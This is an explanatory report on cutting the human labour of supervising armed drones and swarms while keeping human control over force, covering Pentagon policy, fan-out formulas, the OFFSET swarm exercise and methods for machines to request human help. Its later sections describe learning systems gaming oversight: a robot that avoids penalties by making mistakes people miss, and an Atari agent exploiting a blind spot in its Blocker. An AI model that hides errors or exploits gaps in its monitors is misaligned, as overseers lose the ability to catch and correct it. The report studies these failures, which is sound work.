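# Reducing the human work of supervising weapons, and the rules that require human control over force

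## What does it cost to keep people in charge of weapons, and who wants to change that?

Human supervision of weapons is the work people do to steer, aim, approve, correct and stop armed machines. With most armed drones, this work is split among several jobs. One example is the first-person-view drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into its target while watching video from its camera. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, a typical strike by one such drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A pilot flies the drone. A second operator watches the feeds from sensors and from electronic warfare equipment, which detects and jams radio signals. An engineer prepares the explosive payload, and a commander decides whether to strike.

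Engineers are trying to operate drones with smaller crews, or to let the same crew handle more drones. Meanwhile, armed forces and governments have promised that people will keep judgement or control over the use of force. An intervention is any act by which a person corrects, approves, redirects or stops a machine while it is operating. Engineers want to reduce the number of interventions, but the promise of control depends on at least some of them taking place.

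### Staff, exposure, the radio link and delay

CSIS estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. At that scale, an army can run short of trained crews before it runs short of drones. The range of three to six people describes typical practice and is not a measured average. Each drone in a group needs its own pilot, but one commander can serve several drones. An autopilot that replaced the pilot would still leave the engineer with the same number of payloads to prepare.

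Supervision also exposes people to enemy fire. Remote control takes the pilot out of the aircraft, but small drones have limited radio range, so their crews must stay fairly close to the front. CSIS illustrates the burden of having people in danger with a crewed aircraft, an F-15E fighter that the United States lost over Iran on the night of April 2, 2026. The mission to rescue its crew of two took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. The example is a strong argument for remote control but a weaker one for letting machines make more decisions, since a drone pilot is already out of the aircraft.

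Remote control also depends on a radio link that can fail. Most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats must continuously send video to the operator and receive commands back. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link. The pilot then can neither see nor steer, and the machine usually crashes or drifts off course. CSIS does not estimate how often this happens. As a partial remedy, the pilot can pick the target while the link still works and let the drone steer itself over the last stretch. The problem is harder when a weapon needs a person's approval to attack and loses the link before the approval arrives. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it abandons the attack or carries on.

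Finally, operators need time to look at a picture, judge it and answer. The delay may not matter if the target is a parked truck, but if it is a missile seconds away from a ship, the ship may be lost. The problem is worse when there are many targets. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities, or some 170 a day. CSIS predicts that human operators will not be able to keep up with the volume of data and the pace of decisions in future wars. This prediction is most convincing for defence against incoming weapons, where the attacker sets the pace. An army that chooses when to attack often has minutes to spare.

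### The tasks that make up supervision

Supervising an armed drone involves at least six tasks, and engineers can automate one without touching the others:

- Flying: keeping the aircraft steady, at the right height and speed.
- Navigating: working out a route and following it, if necessary without satellite signals.
- Avoiding collisions with the ground, with obstacles and with friendly aircraft.
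- Finding targets: detecting objects, tracking them and identifying what they are.
- Choosing targets: settling which of those objects to attack.
- Deciding to fire: using the weapon against the chosen target at a particular moment.

An unarmed survey drone also has to fly, navigate and avoid collisions. Mistakes in these tasks can kill people, but unlike choosing a target, they don't involve deciding whom to attack. Finding targets falls somewhere in between. Software that outlines a vehicle on a screen and labels it a tank has not chosen a target, but it has narrowed the operator's choices, and the operator may never notice an object that the software misses. People use the word "autonomy" for automating any of these tasks, so the word is a poor guide to how much control remains. Whether a labour-saving method weakens human control depends largely on which of these tasks it automates.

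### Three classes of weapon

The usual American terms come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The department sorts weapons by who selects the target. Its definitions don't name particular weapons, so the examples here are ones specialists commonly use.

| Class | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation | Example |
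|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator | Varies; sometimes none | Javelin, an anti-tank missile. The gunner locks it on to a tank, fires and takes cover while it homes in. |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon | Can watch and override | Phalanx, a ship's gun that in automatic mode detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles. |
| Autonomous weapon system without such supervision | The weapon | None required | Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on their source. |

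The department includes the second class in a wider one, autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Phalanx therefore counts as autonomous even while a sailor watches it, ready to intervene. The 2012 definition used "human operator" instead of "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, noted that the department had dropped the word "human" but now defines an operator as a person.

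A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its operator selects either a single object or what the department calls a specific target group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A general type of tank, wherever it turns up, does not qualify. The weapon may search for and identify targets before the operator chooses, and afterwards it may rank the selected targets, time its own shot and guide itself in. So of the six tasks, only the choice of target determines a weapon's class. A drone that flies itself, finds a tank and times its own attack is still semi-autonomous if a person picked that tank or its formation.

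The Department of Defense also lets missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the selected targets in view when it switches on. The operator's choice then rests partly on a prediction of where the enemy will be. A weapon's class therefore depends on how its makers and users intend it to work, and does not show how long the operator looked at the target or how much the operator knew.

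Outside the department's definitions, people more often talk about a loop, the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement (the use of a weapon against a particular target). With a human "on the loop", the machine goes ahead by itself unless the person watching stops it. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 reissue, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy. The 2023 glossary has no entry for it either. The terms fit some weapons badly, such as the Javelin missile, whose gunner is in the loop until launch but not afterward.

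These categories are under review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the update to cover software as well as drones and missiles. They argue that software combining sensor feeds and assigning targets to a whole fleet can select targets before any drone moves, and that officials should class it as an autonomous weapon if it selects and engages targets without an operator. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions rather than start again.

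### Who wants fewer operators per machine

In the United States, the main sponsor of efforts to reduce the work of supervising weapons is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office created in 2025. It took over Replicator, a Biden administration programme to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, mainly for use in the Pacific. Directing that many drones is harder than buying them. In January 2026 DAWG, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, offered up to $100 million for software that would let a commander direct a fleet of different machines by voice, text or touch. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, asked for tools that take orders in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming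 behaviors". With such tools, one person could do work that would otherwise need a pilot for every machine.

Donovan wanted the software to increase "speed and tempo" and to ensure that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", always understands what the system is doing and why. The announcement contains no target for the number of machines per commander and no test of whether the commander has understood.

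DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request was for all unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and sustainment, so not all of it is spending on autonomy. The request is better evidence that the Pentagon wants more drones than that it wants fewer operators, although a force that buys drones on this scale will struggle to find a crew for each.

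Congress may never approve most of the money. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass certain budget bills. By late November 2026, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, was saying that Congress had run out of time for it (Beinart, 2026, *Coons: Congress ‘Out Of Time’ To Do Reconciliation*). In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains about reliance on "one-time infusions of cash" but does not object to drones as such. It recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, spread over many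 areas that include drones.

On June 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put DAWG under a single manager for unmanned systems, whose remit includes autonomy and swarming software. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) issued the order as *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Hegseth told the manager to field these systems fast and told the department's policy office to coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the manager, which gives the official responsible for fielding them quickly a say in the rules.

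Three months later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer because, he said, war was changing faster than "the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). He meant the process of buying weapons, not of deciding to fire them. An internal memo of November 30 sets a deadline of October 1, 2027 for the command to reach its initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, though the memo's signatories, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Its start-up money also depends on a reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

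West and Strasiser describe the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". They also want the armed services to create career fields for robotics, so they evidently expect the services to still need people, but in different jobs.

### What advocates of human control fear

Human Rights Watch opposes autonomous weapons on ethical, legal, accountability and security grounds. Advocates of human control fear that a machine will kill civilians, or soldiers trying to surrender, because it cannot read a situation as a person would. They also fear that nobody will be held responsible for such a death, since the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer did not foresee the circumstances. Many expect governments to use force more readily when fewer of their own people are at risk. Human Rights Watch adds that the Defense Department itself acknowledges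 many ways these weapons can fail, from coding errors to jamming and decoys. Another fear is that, even when a weapon has an operator, that person may have so many machines to watch, and so little time for each, that approval becomes a formality. Some of these concerns have reached Congress, where Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

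Neither camp proposes to remove people altogether. Donovan wants a commander who understands the fleet. An autopilot that frees a pilot to study the target could serve both his purpose and the campaigners'. Software that chooses the target, or that gives a person two seconds to object, is harder to defend to both camps. Can armed forces cut the work of supervision enough to solve their staffing problem and still leave people in control of whom their weapons attack?

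## How many machines can one person supervise?

The number of machines one person can operate at once, which researchers call the fan-out, depends mostly on how long each machine works well without attention and on whether the person directs machines individually or in groups. In simulations from the 2000s, one operator handled between one and twelve aircraft or missiles. At a US Army training site in 2021, one person directed about a hundred small robots, some of them simulated, by giving orders to groups.

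### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two lengths of time. Their example is a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction and a distance, and it drives until it has gone that far or meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long the robot makes acceptable progress without attention. Interaction time is how long the user needs to set it going again. One robot therefore takes up a fixed share of the user's time, which is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

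fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone flies acceptably for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's help. Each drone uses one minute of the operator's time in every ten, so the operator can serve ten drones in turn, and the fan-out is ten. The first drone needs help again as soon as the operator finishes with the tenth, which leaves the operator no free time.

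Few people can work without pause for long. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each drone in the example takes 10 percent of the operator's time, so the practical limit is seven drones. If engineers lengthen the neglect time to nineteen minutes, each drone takes 5 percent, the fan-out rises to twenty, and the practical limit rises to fourteen. Halving the interaction time to thirty seconds instead, with neglect time still at nine minutes, helps almost as much, giving a fan-out of nineteen and a practical limit of thirteen. The 70 percent threshold is a rule of thumb for when performance drops, and an operator who stays below it may still make bad decisions.

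Olsen and Goodrich point out that neglect time and interaction time affect each other. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions in formal logic might run for hours unattended, but writing the instructions could take longer than steering it. Interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. Users who distrust a robot step in early, which shortens its neglect time whatever its abilities. Engineers can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The job can also limit how many robots are useful, even when the operator could supervise more. If there are only two targets, for example, a third robot adds nothing.

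For weapons, the biggest problem is the definition of "acceptable" performance. Neglect time ends when performance drops below a threshold, and the designer chooses both the threshold and the measure. For an assault, Olsen and Goodrich suggest counting targets destroyed and losses taken. By that measure, a drone that attacks the wrong truck might never appear to need attention, so its neglect time would be long and its fan-out high. A high fan-out is therefore evidence that one person can keep many machines productive, but not that the person controls what they attack.

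### Waiting for attention

The formula describes an ideal operator who turns to each machine the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the earlier example waits one minute for attention, the fan-out drops from ten to five and a half.

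Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Most participants were officers or officer cadets. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when new threats or targets appeared. Three people tried each of the four versions of the control software. In three versions, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons by hand. In the fourth, the software armed and fired them by itself when the aircraft was at its assigned target at the right time, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

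Problems that the operators had not noticed accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in quiet sessions and 72 percent in busy ones. Some operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target. Others let one fly into a danger zone while they were doing nothing else. In the busy sessions, counting the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The smallest drop came with the veto, which should have removed most reasons for waiting. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so small a group. But unnoticed problems made up a similar share of the waiting in every version, which suggests that better software for firing does not prevent inattention. A machine that reliably alerts the operator when it needs help would address this more directly.

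One version highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became absorbed in tidying the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. In busy sessions, they left problems waiting significantly longer than the people using the veto did. Advice takes time to read and weigh, so software meant to reduce an operator's work can add to it.

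### Plays and vetoes

Designers can raise fan-out by letting one order replace several. In "play-calling", an idea borrowed from team sports, the operator picks a named plan and software fills in the details. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, a prototype that lets one operator control a mix of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. To watch a building from the air, the operator calls the play for air surveillance. One program then recommends a vehicle, taking into account how soon it could arrive and how much fuel it would use, and a second program plans the vehicle's part in the task.

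Calling a play is quicker than choosing a vehicle and plotting its route, so interaction time falls. How much control the operator keeps depends on what the play leaves to the software. A play for watching a named building leaves it the flying, navigation and choice of vehicle. One for attacking any armour in a valley would also leave it the choice of targets, and might take the operator no longer to call.

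Another method is to move the operator from "in the loop", approving each action, to "on the loop", where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it. This saves the most time when the operator lets most actions pass without examining them. An operator who studies every proposed shot as carefully as before saves only the time it takes to press a button. So if a veto greatly increases the number of machines one person can supervise, that person is probably examining their actions less.

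*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier experiments to find which kinds of automation were associated with one person supervising more machines. In all the drone and missile studies, software kept the vehicles stable in flight. The experiments differed in whether people or software handled navigation and mission decisions, such as which target to attack.

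| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, little automation | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Operator approves | Operator | 2 |
| Military drones (three studies) | Operator approves, or in one study sometimes vetoes | Operator approves, or in one study sometimes picks from several options | 4 to 5 |
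| Munitions that search an area | Automatic | Operator approves or vetoes | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Controller can veto | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | Operator approves | 12 |

The highest number, twelve, came from a study of Tomahawk missiles in which the operator still approved mission decisions. It differed from the studies with four or five drones in having fully automatic navigation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to save labour without giving up the choice of targets, but Tomahawks are an easy case because they fly fast and one way, leaving little time or fuel for a person to do more than set their goals. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues had to judge the level of automation in each study after the fact, and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether the operator was coping. All of the experiments were simulations.

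The evidence on vetoes is mixed. Some of the same researchers had found that a veto improved the scheduling and execution of tasks. But in other experiments in the review, with up to four drones, approval gave better performance than a veto, and operators understood the situation better and trusted the system more. However, approval can overwhelm an operator when there are many proposals, and it can become a habit. In one experiment with combat drones, operators got used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals and destroyed more objects that were not targets. The researchers tested as many as eight drones per operator but limited their final design to four.

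### From CODE to OFFSET

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has worked on the problem since at least the early 2000s. Its programme CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software to let one person supervise a group of existing military drones where jamming makes radio links unreliable. The drones shared information and divided up tasks. In flight tests in Arizona in 2018 and 2019, they continued a mission as planned after losing contact with their commander. CODE lengthened the formula's neglect time to cover a broken link, but the commander could not change anything until the link came back.

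A second programme, OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), dealt with much larger numbers of cheaper machines. DARPA held six field exercises at US military training sites for urban combat, the last at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured how hard that last exercise was for the people in charge, and its short answer is that one person can supervise such a swarm.

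Adams and colleagues were part of a team, led by the company Raytheon BBN, that used four models of small drone and one model of ground robot, costing between about $750 and $3,900 each. Simulated vehicles supplemented the real ones and looked much the same to the commander. The two commanders, who usually took turns, had both helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The researchers collected data during twelve shifts, most between one and three and a half hours long.

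In the shifts that Adams and colleagues measured, no commander working alone had a hundred real vehicles in action at the same time. The largest shift had 140 real vehicles (110 drones and 30 ground robots) and 50 simulated ones, but two commanders worked it, each responsible for half of the area. Together they sent out 110 different vehicles. A shift two days earlier, with 91 real vehicles, was a better test of a single commander. The commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes and, after the team had added 30 simulated ones, a total of 103. These were not all active at once, because drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies put many vehicles out of action. The team had also planned a shift with 118 real vehicles and one commander, but the radio network kept failing, and they restarted with 81.

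#### What the commanders did

The commander worked in a closed room wearing a virtual reality headset, with no direct view of the vehicles. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move through. Icons marked the vehicles and whatever they had found. At the start of a shift, the commander loaded a mission plan that the team had written beforehand, then triggered its parts one by one. In the first phase, the vehicles usually surveyed the buildings. In the second, they used the survey results to locate an important target, and in the third they tried to "secure" it.

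Between phases the commander issued further orders, called tactics, such as surveying a building or returning to base. One tactic could go to many vehicles. On the day with 91 real vehicles, the opening plan contained only eight tactics, and a later tactic was meant for nearly sixty vehicles. Commanding vehicles in groups is the main reason the numbers are so much higher than in the simulations of the 2000s. The original formula is based on the time a person spends on each machine, but these commanders spent most of their time on groups.

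Software did much of the work. It planned routes, avoided obstacles, and chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment unless the commander named particular ones. When a drone's battery ran low, the software could send a replacement. The commanders also had limited say over the mission. Another member of the team told them which plans and tactics to issue, and one commander said there was no real way to amend a plan once it was running. Commanders had to respond to new discoveries by adding tactics.

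The commanders also didn't have to work out what the vehicles had found. DARPA had put up printed tags, similar to QR codes, to stand for civilians, enemies, explosives and important targets. A drone's camera read the tag, and software looked up its meaning and triggered any response the vehicle needed. A vehicle "neutralised" an enemy by exchanging Bluetooth signals with a device rather than firing a real weapon, and an enemy could neutralise a vehicle in the same way.

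Many other people kept the swarm going at Fort Campbell. They watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, ran the software that passed on orders, and walked through the launch area with a device that revived neutralised drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a team that also worked to OFFSET's objectives, lists five human roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the health of the vehicles, an operations officer, and support staff in the field. In that team the operator turned the mission plan into orders, and the commander did not direct the swarm. A ratio of one person to a hundred machines covers only one of these jobs, and an army that adopted such a swarm would still need to staff the others.

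#### How hard the work was

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from sensor readings. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks, a type of machine-learning program, turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. The researchers combined these estimates with a figure for visual workload to produce a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, and counted 60 or more as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

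Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 percent) reached the overload threshold. The average score was 47. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, but a third of all cases came from the day when important visitors were watching. The team wanted to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for them, and in those 35 minutes 16 percent of the commander's scores were in overload.

The commanders' overload had more to do with problems during the operation than with the number of vehicles. On the visitors' day, drones and ground robots got in each other's way near the launch area, and the commander issued new orders to free them instead of waiting for them to clear the jam themselves. The longest overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day during the network failures, when hardly any real vehicles were flying. Both commanders found it tiring to pick individual vehicles by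 hand. One described being told to launch only the simulated drones from a group that also included real ones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Conversations with colleagues and late data added to the load. At one point, which the commander recalled as "flying blind," the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

The scores are shaky. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That average could not reflect changes in the commanders' visual workload, which was probably among their heaviest burdens. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values in a plausible range. Stress appears to have inflated the physical scores, which would make overload look more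 common than it was. The commanders' own ratings were lower, averaging 33. The data support the claim that two experts found the job manageable most of the time, but they don't show how a newly trained soldier would do.

#### What this means for armed swarms

OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can launch a large group of robots, send them to search a town and redirect them as information comes in. It is only weak evidence that the same person could supervise a hundred weapons, because the tags removed the hardest part of the job, which is telling a fighter from a civilian or noticing that software has confused the two. Adams and colleagues expect that sensors would make more mistakes if they had to recognise real objects, which might increase the commander's workload.

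The commanders could not have checked the identifications by eye. In earlier exercises the team had tried sending them live video, but it was of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network was slow and vehicles kept losing contact. Inside buildings there was no connection. Adams and colleagues think a commander could handle a few video feeds, though this would add to the workload. If each of a hundred armed drones found one possible target an hour, and the commander looked at each target for 30 seconds, the checks would take 50 minutes. That is 83 percent of the hour, which is above the 70 percent threshold even without counting the time needed to give other orders.

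### Plain-language orders

The largest current American effort to raise fan-out is the Orchestrator contest, the Pentagon's $100 million prize for software that takes orders in plain language. The Pentagon wants any member of the armed forces to be able to use the software, not just trained pilots, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). It must also work with different drones from different manufacturers (Defense One, 2026). Cummings, Bruni and colleagues suspected that the variety of vehicles might limit an operator more than the number does, but every experiment in the 2007 review except the air traffic study used identical vehicles.

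The organisers planned the contest to run for six months in five phases. Companies begin with software alone and later move on to real vehicles. The Pentagon describes the later work as "target-related awareness and sharing" and, eventually, "launch to termination" (DroneDJ, 2026), so the contest covers handling information about targets as well as flying and navigation. Elon Musk's companies are among the entrants, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew on February 11, 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

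The fan-out formula gives one number for a steady state, but in combat a swarm shrinks as the enemy shoots drones down and grows when reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how such changes affect the operator.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could turn spoken orders into instructions for machines. This could relieve operators of some of the chores that wore out the OFFSET commanders, such as picking vehicles one by one or placing a waypoint to within two feet. The models are less likely to reduce the time operators spend thinking. Olsen and Goodrich argued that most interaction effort is mental, and someone who gives an order by voice still has to understand the situation first. The operator also has to check that the software has interpreted the order correctly. This check counts as interaction time, and operators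 will be tempted to skip it when the software is usually right.

Plain-language commands also let an operator delegate a lot in a few words. An operator who says "follow the truck I've marked and hit it when it stops" has chosen the target, while one who says "stop anything that crosses the bridge" has left that choice to the software. Both orders take about five seconds to give, so they count the same when calculating fan-out.

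## How does a machine decide when to ask for human help?

One person can supervise more machines if each machine calls for help when it needs it. Such calls could also have alerted Cummings and Mitchell's operators to many of the problems they failed to notice. But each call takes up the supervisor's time, so engineers write software that weighs that time against the benefit of help. The software may learn from a penalty for each intervention, send a request when its uncertainty passes a threshold, or rank machines when several need the same few supervisors. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on robot arms, video games and exploration robots, so any conclusion about weapons is an inference.

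### A price for each request

Many of these methods use reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that links what it senses to what it does. The simplest way to make such a program economical with human help is to subtract a price for each request:

score = task reward − (price × number of requests)

Suppose a robot earns 100 points for finishing a job and loses 5 points each time it asks a human for help. If it has a 90 percent chance of finishing alone and a 98 percent chance with help, asking adds 8 points to its expected reward and subtracts 5, so it should ask. If the penalty were 10 points, it should continue alone.

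The penalty for asking for help represents how much task performance the designer will give up to avoid one interruption. It usually stands for the operator's time and the delay while the machine waits. In this simple form, the penalty is the same for every request, whatever the request is about, and has meaning only relative to the task reward. If the reward counts destroyed targets, the penalty is the number of targets the designer will give up to avoid an interruption. A mistaken attack on a civilian car lowers the score only if the designer has included such mistakes in the reward.

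In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) write their objective in this form, with a penalty for every time step in which a person intervenes. They trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. Normally a person watches the arm while it learns and takes over when it gets stuck. Deng and colleagues added a program that estimates how close the arm is to success. If the estimate stalls or falls for a while, the program steers the arm towards a state from which an earlier attempt went well. A single low estimate doesn't trigger it, because the arm often passes through awkward moments, such as when a part first touches its socket. With the standard method, people controlled the arm for 34.3 percent of the training steps. The new program cut this to 14.6 percent, and the success rate after training rose from 81 to 88 percent, measured over 20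 attempts at each task.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents software that chooses between letting the arm continue, steering it back to a demonstrated path, and running a scripted movement. The penalty for help now applies to the two automated kinds, and human takeover remains only as a safety override outside the calculation. The software sometimes withholds help to test how well the arm performs without it. The human intervention rate was 0.77 percent, compared with 54 percent for the standard method, and the arm succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. These figures cover training a robot, not supervising one in use. They also leave out the time people spend watching without intervening, even though the safety override depends on someone watching.

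A penalty can also teach a robot to avoid whatever makes people step in. The method in *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the robot's last few actions before a human takeover, the final one most heavily, and keeps the penalty small enough not to overwhelm the reward for success. A robot can avoid such a penalty by making fewer mistakes or, equally well, by making mistakes that the person does not notice.

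### Imitating a person who blocks mistakes

An early experiment showed that a learning program can find its supervisor's blind spots. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn Atari games without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes. These were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

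For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame as a program played a slowed-down game. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, a safe action was sent to the game instead, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then used the record of blocked and permitted actions to train a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person. They set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in the data, which meant it also blocked some actions needlessly. The Blocker then took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

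No catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but only at the second attempt. The first Blocker worked well for 16 million frames. Then the program playing the game learned to score more by waiting in the top right corner to be killed, which let it replay part of the easy first level. The Blocker's training data included nothing like this, and it failed to block the behavior. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

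They also tried the penalty without the blocking that had prevented catastrophes. The penalty alone reduced the number of catastrophes, but the game program never stopped causing them, even when the penalty was larger than anything it could gain. In Pong, this happened because the program forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone after avoiding it for a while, and had to make the mistake again.

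The human work needed to train a Blocker is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations for each catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four hours. The Blocker then replaced the human for the rest of training, which in a harder game might have taken a person more than a year to watch. This saving depends on the program attempting catastrophes often at the start. Once it had learned to play Pong, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A weapon that rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter would have the same problem, because gathering examples of its remaining mistakes would take more human work as it improved.

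Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the person rest while the program handles familiar situations and calling them back for anything new. They added that the rule for calling the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### Asking when the software is unsure

Machines most commonly ask for human help when their uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A program that classifies images gives each possible label a probability, for example 70 percent "truck" and 20 percent "tank". Software turns these probabilities into a single uncertainty score. If the score is below the threshold, the machine acts on the most likely label. Otherwise, it asks a person or defaults to a safe behaviour, such as waiting. Lowering the threshold leads to more requests and fewer errors.

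Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested confidence thresholds on programs that recognise human activities. On one set of first-person videos, the program chose the wrong label 36.5 percent of the time. When it acted only on the 10 percent of cases in which it was most confident, it was still wrong 19.9 percent of the time. A more accurate program would make fewer confident errors. On a dataset of readings from wearable motion sensors and gaze trackers, where the program was right about 96 percent of the time, thresholds removed most of its errors even when the researchers deleted half of each recording.

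The results were worse for activities missing from the training data. On the first-person videos, the program's average confidence was 74 percent for unfamiliar activities and 66 percent for familiar ones. An unfamiliar activity often looks like a familiar one, so the program confidently gives it the familiar label. An uncertainty threshold would therefore tend to fail to refer to a human the cases that Saunders and colleagues said the rule must never miss. For a weapon, the unfamiliar case might be a type of farm vehicle that looks like a rocket launcher and was missing from the training images.

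Gaus and colleagues compared seven ways of calculating uncertainty and found that they led to almost the same decisions. The threshold of uncertainty for asking for help mattered far more. In a simple simulation of a robot moving through a narrow passage, loosening this threshold raised the collision rate from 7 to 35 percent. Collisions also rose substantially when the robot kept driving straight ahead after asking for help instead of waiting. A weapon that continues its attack while waiting for approval would have the same weakness.

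A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust as the machine learns. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) replaces it with a program that learns to predict when a human would step in. As the robot's behaviour becomes more like the human's, the program predicts fewer interventions, and the robot requests help less often.

### Asking when help would be useful

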